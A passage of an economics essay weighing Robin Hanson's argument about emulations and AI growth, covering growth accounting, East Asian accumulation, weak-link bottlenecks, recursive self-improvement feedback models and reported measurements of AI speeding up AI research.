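Capital's share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other equipment, and labour's share is the fraction that goes to workers. If capital earns 40 percent of income and the capital stock grows 3 percent in a year, capital contributes 1.2 percentage points of growth. Economists don't measure productivity growth directly. They measure the other sources of growth and call the remainder total factor productivity, so it includes innovation along with any errors in the other terms.

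Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, explains the distinction with a man who digs a ditch faster because he has a bulldozer instead of a shovel. He has more capital but is no more efficient. A second bulldozer would help him little, which is why an economy can't raise output per person forever by adding machines.

A rough calculation with numbers close to the US ones shows how much growth depends on innovation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put productivity growth in US private business at 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Suppose that capital's share is 40 percent, the workforce grows 1 percent a year, and firms invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output. Output then grows 3 percent a year: 1.2 points from productivity, 1.2 from capital and 0.6 from labour. Output per worker grows 2 percent a year, which matches the average growth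 of US income per person over the past 150 years (Conversable Economist, 2026).

If innovation stopped, growth would eventually fall to 1 percent, the growth rate of the workforce, and output per worker would stop rising. Innovation is therefore responsible for two of the three percentage points of growth, although growth accounting attributes only 1.2 to it. The other 0.8 comes from machines that firms add only because innovation keeps making them worthwhile.

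This affects Hanson's arithmetic. He wrote that today's economy grows "mainly" through innovation, but his calculation treats innovation as the only source of growth, with one step of innovation for each doubling of the economy. If innovation's share of growth fell from two thirds to a half, each doubling would bring a quarter less innovation, not half less. The amount of innovation that now takes ten doublings would then take a little over 13, not 20.

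### An economy that builds its own workers

If firms can manufacture workers, labour grows through investment just as capital does. Doubling the machines and the workers together doubles output, and the second bulldozer comes with a second driver. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation *Y = AK*, in which output is proportional to the stock of things people have built. Growth then needs no innovation:

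*growth rate = share of output invested ÷ years of output needed to buy the capital stock − depreciation rate*

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Investment therefore adds 8 percent to the capital stock each year, and after wear the stock grows by 3 percent. If workers could be copied for almost nothing, output could keep growing at that rate without innovation, but copying alone would not make it grow any faster.

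Faster growth requires more investment or more output from each machine. Cheap workers would raise output per machine, since firms could run every machine day and night with a larger crew. With labour's share at 60 percent, ten times as many workers per machine would raise output per machine about fourfold (10^0.6). The capital stock would then be worth 7.5 months of output instead of 2.5 years. The table excludes the cost of the copies and any innovation.

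| Value of the capital stock | Share of output invested | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years of output | 20% | 23 years |
| 2.5 years of output | 50% | 4.6 years |
| 7.5 months of output | 20% | 2.6 years |
| 7.5 months of output | 50% | 11 months |
| 3 weeks of output | 50% | 1 month |

Hanson's monthly doubling belongs in the last row. He based it on factories and machine shops, but the average for the whole economy is much longer because the capital stock also includes houses, roads and offices. An em economy could do without many of these, but it would still need power stations and chip plants. To double every month, its capital would have to pay for itself about forty times as fast as capital does now.

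### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written long before his book, Hanson modeled what would happen if computers could take over human jobs. In his model, computers at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They complement people, so wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, they start to replace people, and from then on a person can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

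In its simplest version, the growth rate is

*growth = (g + αn + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)*

Here *g* is the improvement in general technology, *n* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. The shares of output that go to labour, ordinary capital and computers are *α*, *β* and *γ*. Hanson set them at 25, 50 and 2 percent. He assumed that technology improves 1 percent a year, population grows 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, output grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years.

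When machines can do people's work, labour's 25 percent share moves to computers. Setting labour's share (*α*) to zero and computers' share (*γ*) to 27 percent raises growth to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving about every two years, though people who own a constant share of the capital still get richer. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that labour keeps a 5 percent share, output doubles every 27 months.

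Nearly all of the extra growth comes from cheaper computers, which are a form of innovation, so this result gives little support to the third premise. If computer prices stopped falling after machines had taken over, the formula would give growth of about 4.3 percent, the same as before. The three shares add up to only 77 percent because Hanson wanted a conservative estimate and assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. This assumption rules out growth through accumulation alone.

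Accumulation still makes each innovation raise output more. With computer prices and population constant, general technology has to improve by 39 percent to double output in the first phase, but by only 17 percent once machines do the work. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling then requires slightly less than half as much innovation, which is very close to the factor of two that Hanson later used for ems.

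The model's answer about relative pace also depends on what drives innovation. In the version above, computers improve on a fixed calendar schedule. Their price halves eight times per economic doubling before machines take over and 0.8 times afterwards, so hardware progress relative to the economy falls tenfold. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves with the economy's total output to date. Computer prices then halve eight times per economic doubling, however fast the economy grows.

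Learning by doing also makes growth much more sensitive to automation. If labour's share falls from 25 to 24.1 percent, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and if the share reaches 24 percent, growth accelerates without limit. Hanson preferred the version in which technology improves on a fixed schedule because it was less dramatic. But his argument about ems assumes that innovation speeds up along with the economy, which is closer to learning by doing.

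### Three doublings in Singapore

No economy has manufactured workers, but several in East Asia expanded their workforces and capital very quickly between the 1960s and 1990. Singapore is the most extreme case. Krugman reports that the employed share of its population rose from 27 to 51 percent between 1966 and 1990, while investment rose from 11 percent of output to more than 40. More than half of its workers had no formal education in 1966, but by 1990 two thirds had finished secondary school.

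In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) compiled growth accounts for Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. He counted workers by sex, age and education, and capital by type. He concluded that output in these economies had grown at an almost unprecedented rate, but productivity had not. The table uses the figures he published a year later, as Felipe and McCombie give them, with contributions in percentage points per year.

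| Economy | Output growth per year | From capital | From labour | From productivity | Productivity's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Taiwan, 1963–90 | 9.4% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 28% |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.7% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The last column in effect measures innovation per economic doubling. It was 40 percent in the American example above, so all four economies doubled with less productivity growth than the United States did. Singapore doubled three times in 24 years with almost none.

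Krugman compared Singapore with the Soviet Union, which had also grown quickly by mobilising workers and capital. He expected Singapore's growth to slow as the Soviet Union's had, because it couldn't keep increasing either input so quickly. Singapore had already raised employment from 27 to 51 percent of its population and couldn't double it again, and he thought an investment share of 70 percent would be ridiculous.

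An economy with copied workers would escape these particular limits. According to Young, Singapore's capital grew about three percentage points a year faster than its output. Each new machine therefore added less than the one before, and the country had to invest an ever larger share of its income to keep growing. If it could have manufactured workers as fast as machines, a constant investment share would have been enough.

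The figures for Singapore set off a long dispute. Chang-Tai Hsieh calculated productivity from prices instead of quantities. If an economy produces more from the same inputs, the extra income should go to workers as higher wages or to owners of capital as higher returns. If Singapore had grown only by adding machines, the return on each machine should have fallen. Hsieh found that it had stayed constant, and he estimated productivity growth at more than two percentage points a year above Young's figure, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revised TFP growth for Singapore looks much better* (2012). Young had already answered an earlier version in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs*, arguing that Hsieh's data, once corrected for errors, gave results close to Young's own.

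Fernald and Neiman (2011) offered an explanation for the gap. Singapore's government gave some firms cheap capital and tax breaks, and some firms earned monopoly profits that shrank over time relative to their capital. Hsieh's measure of the return to capital reflected what the unfavoured firms paid and missed both effects. After adjusting for these effects, Fernald and Neiman found that Singapore's technology had worsened slightly over two decades, much as Young had estimated. The favoured firms' output grew nearly 10 percent a year while their technology got worse.

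Even Hsieh's figures fit the premise fairly well. He estimated that productivity in Singapore grew 1.8 percent a year, which is still only 22 percent of output growth. On his figures, Taiwan is the only one of the four economies where productivity accounts for at least as large a share of growth as in the United States.

Felipe and McCombie reject the whole exercise. The formula weights capital and labour by their shares of income, which is correct only if markets are competitive and firms pay each input what it adds to output. Economists rarely test these assumptions, and when Kim and Lau did, for the same four economies, the assumptions failed. But Kim and Lau, using a method that didn't need those assumptions, found no productivity growth in any of the four.

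East Asia's growth is good evidence that accumulation can drive several doublings with little innovation. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because these economies could buy machines that other countries had invented. The fastest of them also took almost seven years to double.

### Slow tasks and scarce land

Copying workers would speed up growth much less if some essential input could not be copied. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call such inputs weak links. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

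Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a fraction *s* of spending, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If *σ* is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which reduces the gain to less than 1 percent. They also do the calculation for cognitive work worth a third of the economy. With *σ* at 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth.

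The same reasoning limits how many times accumulation can double output. If 5 percent of tasks always need a person, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by about 3.6, which is less than two doublings. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Hanson's ten or twenty doublings could not happen in such an economy without a great deal of innovation.

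Jones and Tonetti argue that history followed this pattern. They estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of US productivity growth through 2023, because the tasks machines could not do would soon have limited the gains from better machines. For their estimates, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, and the results are sensitive to its answers. On their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1.

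They also simulated future growth, which reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in the whole private economy. If every industry automates the way the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

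Several replies accept the model but dispute how to apply it to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding to the model a stock of digital workers that grows through investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews such objections and counts slow automation among the more compelling ones, but concludes that it is unlikely to prevent very fast growth.

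Ems avoid most of the problem by definition, because an emulation with a suitable robot body could do any job its original could, including the last 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do every task, because their model then becomes the AK economy. Weak links therefore count against the third premise mainly for trained AI systems, which may do most jobs for years before they can do all of them.

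Neither ems nor AI can make more land, so growth still depends partly on innovation. The larger the share of national income a fixed input earns, the more innovation each doubling of output needs. If labour is fixed and earns 60 percent, productivity must rise about 52 percent for output to double in the long run. Young cites an estimate that land earned about 4 percent of Korean income outside farming and housing. If land were the only fixed input and kept that share, productivity would need to rise less than 3 percent per doubling.

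However, land's share of income would probably not stay at 4 percent. Ten doublings would put about a thousand times as many machines and workers on the same land. If nothing could substitute for space or sunlight, rents would take a growing share of income, and each doubling would need more innovation than the last. Growth is therefore most likely to depend less on innovation during the first few doublings, while land is still cheap.

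### More workers means more researchers

Some of the copied workers would do research, so accumulation would also speed up innovation. Jones is known for a theory of this relationship, called semi-endogenous growth. Because ideas get harder to find, lasting innovation requires a research effort that keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti write this as

*new ideas per year ∝ R^λ × Q^φ*

where *R* is research effort and *Q* is the stock of ideas. They set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2. With those values, the stock of ideas grows with the cube root of all the research ever done, so doubling it takes eight times as much research in total.

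If research takes a constant share of output and the economy grows steadily, total past research doubles whenever output does. Each economic doubling then brings the same amount of innovation, whether it takes fifteen years or one month. On this theory, copying workers doesn't permanently reduce innovation per doubling, although Hanson's example, in which growth comes half from accumulation and half from innovation, suggests it would.

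Copying workers may even make growth depend more on innovation. In Jones's theory, the scarce input to innovation is often people rather than spending. If the number of researchers now grows 1 percent a year while output grows 3 percent, copying would let the number of researchers grow as fast as output, and each doubling of output would eventually bring three times as much innovation as it does now.

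But innovation would lag far behind economic growth at first. An economy that has been doubling every fifteen years has done as much research in its history as it would do in 22 years at its current pace. If it suddenly starts doubling every month, the first doubling adds less than two months of research at the old pace. The economy has to double about 7.5 times before total research doubles, so those 7.5 doublings bring only as much innovation as a single one did before.

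This makes it possible to calculate the share instead of assuming it, as Hanson did. The table starts from his ten remaining doublings and shows how many the economy would need after a sudden change in its growth rate, if research keeps a constant share of output and AI advances in step with other innovation. The last column uses *λ* = 0.5, based on Hanson's statement in an Overcoming Bias post that measured research progress seems to grow with about the square root of the number of researchers.

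| Output doubles every | Doublings needed, if progress is proportional to researchers | Doublings needed, if progress grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10 | 10 |
| 5 years | 11.6 | 13 |
| 1 year | 14 | 18 |
| 1 month | 17.5 | 25 |

Hanson's 20 doublings fall between the two results for a monthly doubling, so his factor of two is reasonable for his scenario. But the slowdown comes from a delay rather than from a fixed division between accumulation and innovation. If human-level AI were two of the old doublings away, the economy would need about nine monthly doublings to reach it with proportional progress, more than four times as many. If it were thirty away, the delay would hardly matter. The calculation also leaves out the computers that copied workers run on, which AI researchers could use too.

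Other theories of innovation suggest a larger slowdown. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, a speaker contrasted Jones's view with a Schumpeterian one, in which innovators need a patent or a trade secret to earn back what they spend. Innovation then depends on temporary monopolies as well as on the supply of researchers, so multiplying researchers would speed it up by less than Jones's formula implies. Relatedly, Hanson noted that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that countries that spend more on research don't grow noticeably faster.

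Accumulation and innovation could also reinforce each other, because more output funds more research and the resulting ideas raise output again. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a single number. Growth settles at a steady rate if the number is below one and keeps accelerating if it is above one. They estimate it at 0.95 for the private economy, which implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, and at 2.06 if every industry behaves like computing. Because the first estimate is so close to one, a small error in it could change the long-run forecast from steady to accelerating growth.

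### Doubts about monthly doublings

Bryan Caplan objects that output will never double even once a year. His objection matters more here than for the general claim about relative pace, because the delay in innovation results from the economy speeding up so abruptly. If output never doubles faster than every five years, ten doublings become only 12 or 13, and the third premise has little effect.

Readers of Caplan's post on Econlib challenged him to name the bottleneck. Elias Hakansson argued that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that a month is a reasonable time to double their supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure would take more than a year to double however much technology improved, and mentioned molecular nanotechnology as one way to build things faster.

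Even if Yudkowsky's reply answers Caplan, it weakens the case for an accumulation-driven economy. A factory based on molecular nanotechnology would be a major innovation, so growth that depended on inventing it would not come from copying known machines. Hakansson's reply comes closer to supporting Hanson's argument, but companies now take about two years, not a month, to build a large data centre. Workers who think a thousand times as fast could plan and coordinate construction much more quickly, but they could not speed up every physical step by the same factor.

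A doubling time of one to five years requires much less extreme assumptions. In the investment table, the economy doubles in 4.6 years if it invests half its output and keeps today's ratio of capital to output. At that speed, copied workers would reduce AI progress per doubling for a while, but by well under a factor of two if ten doublings remained.

### Signs in the present economy

The data centre boom is the closest thing so far to growth through manufactured labour. Epoch AI's figures, discussed above, show US investment in computing infrastructure rising from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of output by early 2026. There are two ways to calculate its contribution to growth, and they measure different things.

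Counted as spending, the increase added at most 0.7 percentage points to growth in total. Even if all of it had come in 2025, it would have accounted for about a third of that year's growth, which was a little over 2 percent. The true share is lower, because the investment share took longer than a year to double and many of the chips are imports, which don't count towards US output.

Growth accounting measures how much the new equipment adds to output once it is running. Chips that last five years must earn perhaps 30 percent of their price each year to cover wear and a reasonable profit. At that rate, investment worth 1.4 percent of output adds about 0.4 points to annual growth, before subtracting the old equipment that firms retire. Productivity growth has averaged three times that since 1950. One year's productivity figure for 2025 or 2026 would not show whether this ratio has changed,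 because productivity is calculated as the growth left over after every other term is subtracted, so it includes the errors in all of them.

Income shares are a better sign of whether copied labour is driving growth. If it were, income would move from workers to the owners of computers. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario of full automation, capital's share eventually reaches 100 percent. In US private business, capital's share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. The rise since 2000 is in the direction Hanson's argument requires, but nearly all of it came before language models could do much paid work.

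## Whether automated research would favour AI over everything else

Slower hardware gains and a larger role for accumulation would slow AI progress relative to economic growth only if nothing else sped it up by as much. Hanson's fourth premise is that nothing else would. He expected the boosts to AI research to total less than a factor of two, while his critics expected far more.

### Why AI research might pull ahead

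Firms can copy and speed up automated researchers, and AI research rarely has to wait for physical processes. Whoever reached human-level AI first would also gain so much that firms might assign their automated researchers to AI before anything else. On this view, AI would advance rapidly before automated research reached the rest of the economy.

Trained AI systems have a further advantage over emulations, because they become better researchers as AI improves.

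### Expensive speed and competing fields

Hanson first replied to his critics that running a copy faster takes proportionately more computing, so it provides no extra labour for the same money. Speed may still add to progress, because a million people working in parallel repeat one another's work, while one fast researcher can take the same steps in order.

He also replied that other fields would speed up too, and that only those that depend on physical processes would lag. A field that depends on them moderately could spend more to make up for it.

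Suppose AI and the other fields that don't have to wait for physical processes supply a fraction *f* of all innovation and speed up equally, while the remaining fields don't speed up at all. AI's pace relative to innovation as a whole then rises by a factor of less than *1/f*. If a quarter of innovation has to wait, AI's relative pace rises by less than a third. It can double only if more than half of innovation has to wait.

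This calculation treats growth as an average over sectors. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, the slowest sectors hold back growth by much more than their share of the economy, and AI research could pull further ahead. The bottlenecks Caplan describes have the same effect, so they make both monthly doublings of output and a slowdown in AI relative to growth less likely.

### The square-root rule

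Hanson's third reply was that the rate of progress grows with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about ten times as fast. The effect on AI's pace relative to economic growth depends on how many researchers other fields gain at the same time. The table assumes all growth comes from innovation.

| Researchers in AI | Researchers elsewhere | AI progress per year | Innovation elsewhere per year | Relative pace of AI |
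|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | No change | 10 times as fast | No change | 10 times as high |
| 100 times as many | 25 times as many | 10 times as fast | 5 times as fast | Twice as high |
| 100 times as many | 100 times as many | 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | No change |

Under the square-root rule, AI's relative pace doubles if its research workforce grows by a factor four times that of other fields. Hanson doubted that anyone would invest so heavily, because the useful returns would be modest. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes two years or less. Companies can't sustain this growth for long, but Hanson's rule allows a larger boost than the limit he set.

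The rule doesn't refute the critics' headline figure either. They multiplied research effort by a hundred billion, the square root of which is about 316,000, so three centuries of work would still take only a little over eight hours. The cost of fast copies and Hanson's doubt about the quality of the copies are stronger objections to their calculation. Some researchers publish a hundred times as much as others, but he thought much of the difference would disappear if firms copied the successful ones and gave them new problems.

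### Tinkering and copied brains

Hanson's fourth reply was that most useful innovation happens outside formal research, in AI as in other fields. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore produce far less than twice the progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar account of how AI advances. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, developers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI agents can do this tinkering because it happens on computers, whereas a factory worker has to be at the machine to find a better way to load it. If automation reaches informal innovation in AI sooner than in other fields, Hanson's observation becomes a reason to expect faster AI progress relative to economic growth.

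His last estimate is that inspecting emulated brains would help by less than a factor of two. No one can check this without an emulation, and it has become less relevant because the automated researchers now in use are trained AI systems. For them, the boost depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research.

### When the feedback sustains itself

People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but some apply the term to any AI system that helps to improve AI, and others only to one that does so without people. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, writing with seven other economists, ask more precisely when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed.

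In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the process down. Cunningham and colleagues show that the acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1*

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another.

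1. *Return to research.* This is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1 percent, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1.
2. *Effect of algorithms on AI.* Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capability index. On the scale that the paper uses, this gives an elasticity of 6.5.
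3. *Effect of AI on research.* Nobody has measured this properly. With the other two values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra index point raises research productivity by about 15 percent.

The first factor also implies that a one-off increase in researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. If Hanson's square-root rule holds, a hundredfold rise in research effort makes progress ten times as fast at first. The speed-up then fades as ideas get harder to find, and algorithms end up a hundred times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If efficiency normally triples every year, that is a lead of about four years. A lasting speed-up requires research effort to keep growing faster than before, and feedback from AI could sustain that growth.

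Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to see whether the third factor had reached 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point. The economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below 9 percent.

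Feedback below the threshold can still speed up AI. If the product of the three factors is *s*, each improvement leads to another *s* times as large, so the total is *1 + s + s² + …*, or *1/(1 − s)*, times the first improvement. The table applies this formula to different estimates of AI's effect on research, assuming that human staff and computing keep growing at their old rates.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 index points | Gain per point | Strength of feedback (*s*) | Eventual pace of AI progress, compared with no feedback |
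|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 1.8-fold | 4% | 0.24 | 1.3 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| About 10-fold | 15% | 1 | Keeps accelerating |

Hanson's limit of a factor of two corresponds to a feedback strength of one half. Anthropic's staff survey, taken at face value, implies a feedback strength slightly above that, and more cautious estimates are well below it.

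The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

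An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Suppose training involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before. Some processes can also be improved only up to a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

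Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones the wider economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own. AI's relative pace would then rise sharply on measures based on programming and mathematics, but AI would be no closer to doing most other jobs.

### A shortage of computing for experiments

The main argument against runaway feedback is that research takes computing as well as thought. However clever AI researchers become, they still have to test their ideas with training runs, which take time on scarce chips.

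Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that the outcome depends on whether more thinking by AI researchers can replace experiments, which need chips. If it can, a growing supply of AI researchers could sustain the acceleration with a fixed number of chips. If thinking and experiments each require the other, adding researchers soon does little to speed up progress.

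Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose that research labour, with a third of the budget, became unlimited while computing stayed fixed. Under the weak-links formula from the discussion of growth, research output would rise by only half if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5. It would rise fivefold at 0.8, nearly fortyfold at 0.9, and without limit at 1 or above.

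The available data can't distinguish between these cases. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Whitfill and Wu's analysis of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful experiments every year.

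Estimates of past returns to software research by Ege Erdil and several co-authors support the sceptical case. As Cunningham and colleagues report them, the estimates imply that software research doesn't sustain its own acceleration without some further feedback, such as AI doing the research. Erdil and two colleagues have also argued that a lack of good training data could hold AI back. More computing wouldn't fix that directly, although AI systems might help to produce the data.

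A shortage of computing can limit the benefits of a discovery as well as the search for it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues include an extreme version of this in an appendix, where better algorithms stop helping once there is too little computing to use them. But they note that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept enlarging the runs. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need larger runs.

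If a shortage of experiments slows AI research, the pace of AI progress again depends on how fast firms add computers. The first two premises of Hanson's argument would then largely hold, even with an unlimited supply of automated researchers.

### What AI companies report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

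The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement runs on its own.

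The two statements can both be true, because AI can speed up several stages of development without speeding up the whole process if the remaining stages take most of the time. Four releases in five weeks also don't amount to four generations of progress, since the models differ in how they trade speed against depth. The October finding is better evidence about relative pace because it covers the whole process.

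Anthropic reports larger effects. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. It has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

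Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model,

*research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5*

so eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times as much code. That leaves them more time for everything else.

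The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. After correcting for this and assuming AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa estimates a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs that add little and that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

Making each researcher 2.8 times as productive doesn't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Using a rule suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises 2.8 to the power of 0.55 and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, but the estimate fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress.

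METR's November estimate is somewhat higher, at roughly a doubling in the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR attributed most of this speedup to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI accounts for more than half of the speedup, it has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

Staff surveys give higher numbers, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

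### Tests of automated AI research

Public contests make it possible to compare AI's discoveries with people's. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

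Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged these contributions shallow to moderate, although one agent discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. Many human records were just as modest, and shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21 in the total improvement. Four successes are too few to show that agents have worse ideas than people, particularly since nobody reported how often the agents failed or how much computing they used.

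METR later ran its own agents on the speedrun and compared their costs with people's. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then looked for the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. In its preliminary runs, that budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.

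GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found some real ones, then stopped finding more. Cunningham compares this to picking apples from only the low branches, which is quick and cheap until those apples are gone. Running the agent again then yields few new improvements, so AI can outperform people on a small budget and still not replace them on a large one.

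Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. That is consistent with a computing bottleneck, but METR thinks its set-up was inefficient. The test also excluded people working with agents, which is how AI companies do most of their research.

Anthropic's internal tests gave the opposite impression. Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, agents working on an AI safety problem closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But the starting code in the first test left a lot of room for improvement, and the second result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The speedrun is harder because people have already spent years finding the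 easy gains.

Independent discovery remains difficult even for recent models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of that method's improvement.

Choosing what to try next may be part of the problem. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

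### Whether other fields gain as much

Using AI for AI research speeds up AI progress relative to other fields only if AI helps those fields less. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public discoveries in three areas to see whether their pace changed around January 2026.

Software security sped up most. Reported flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and Microsoft was reporting flaws about 2.5 times as fast as the year before. The number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly, so the average reported flaw may matter less than before.

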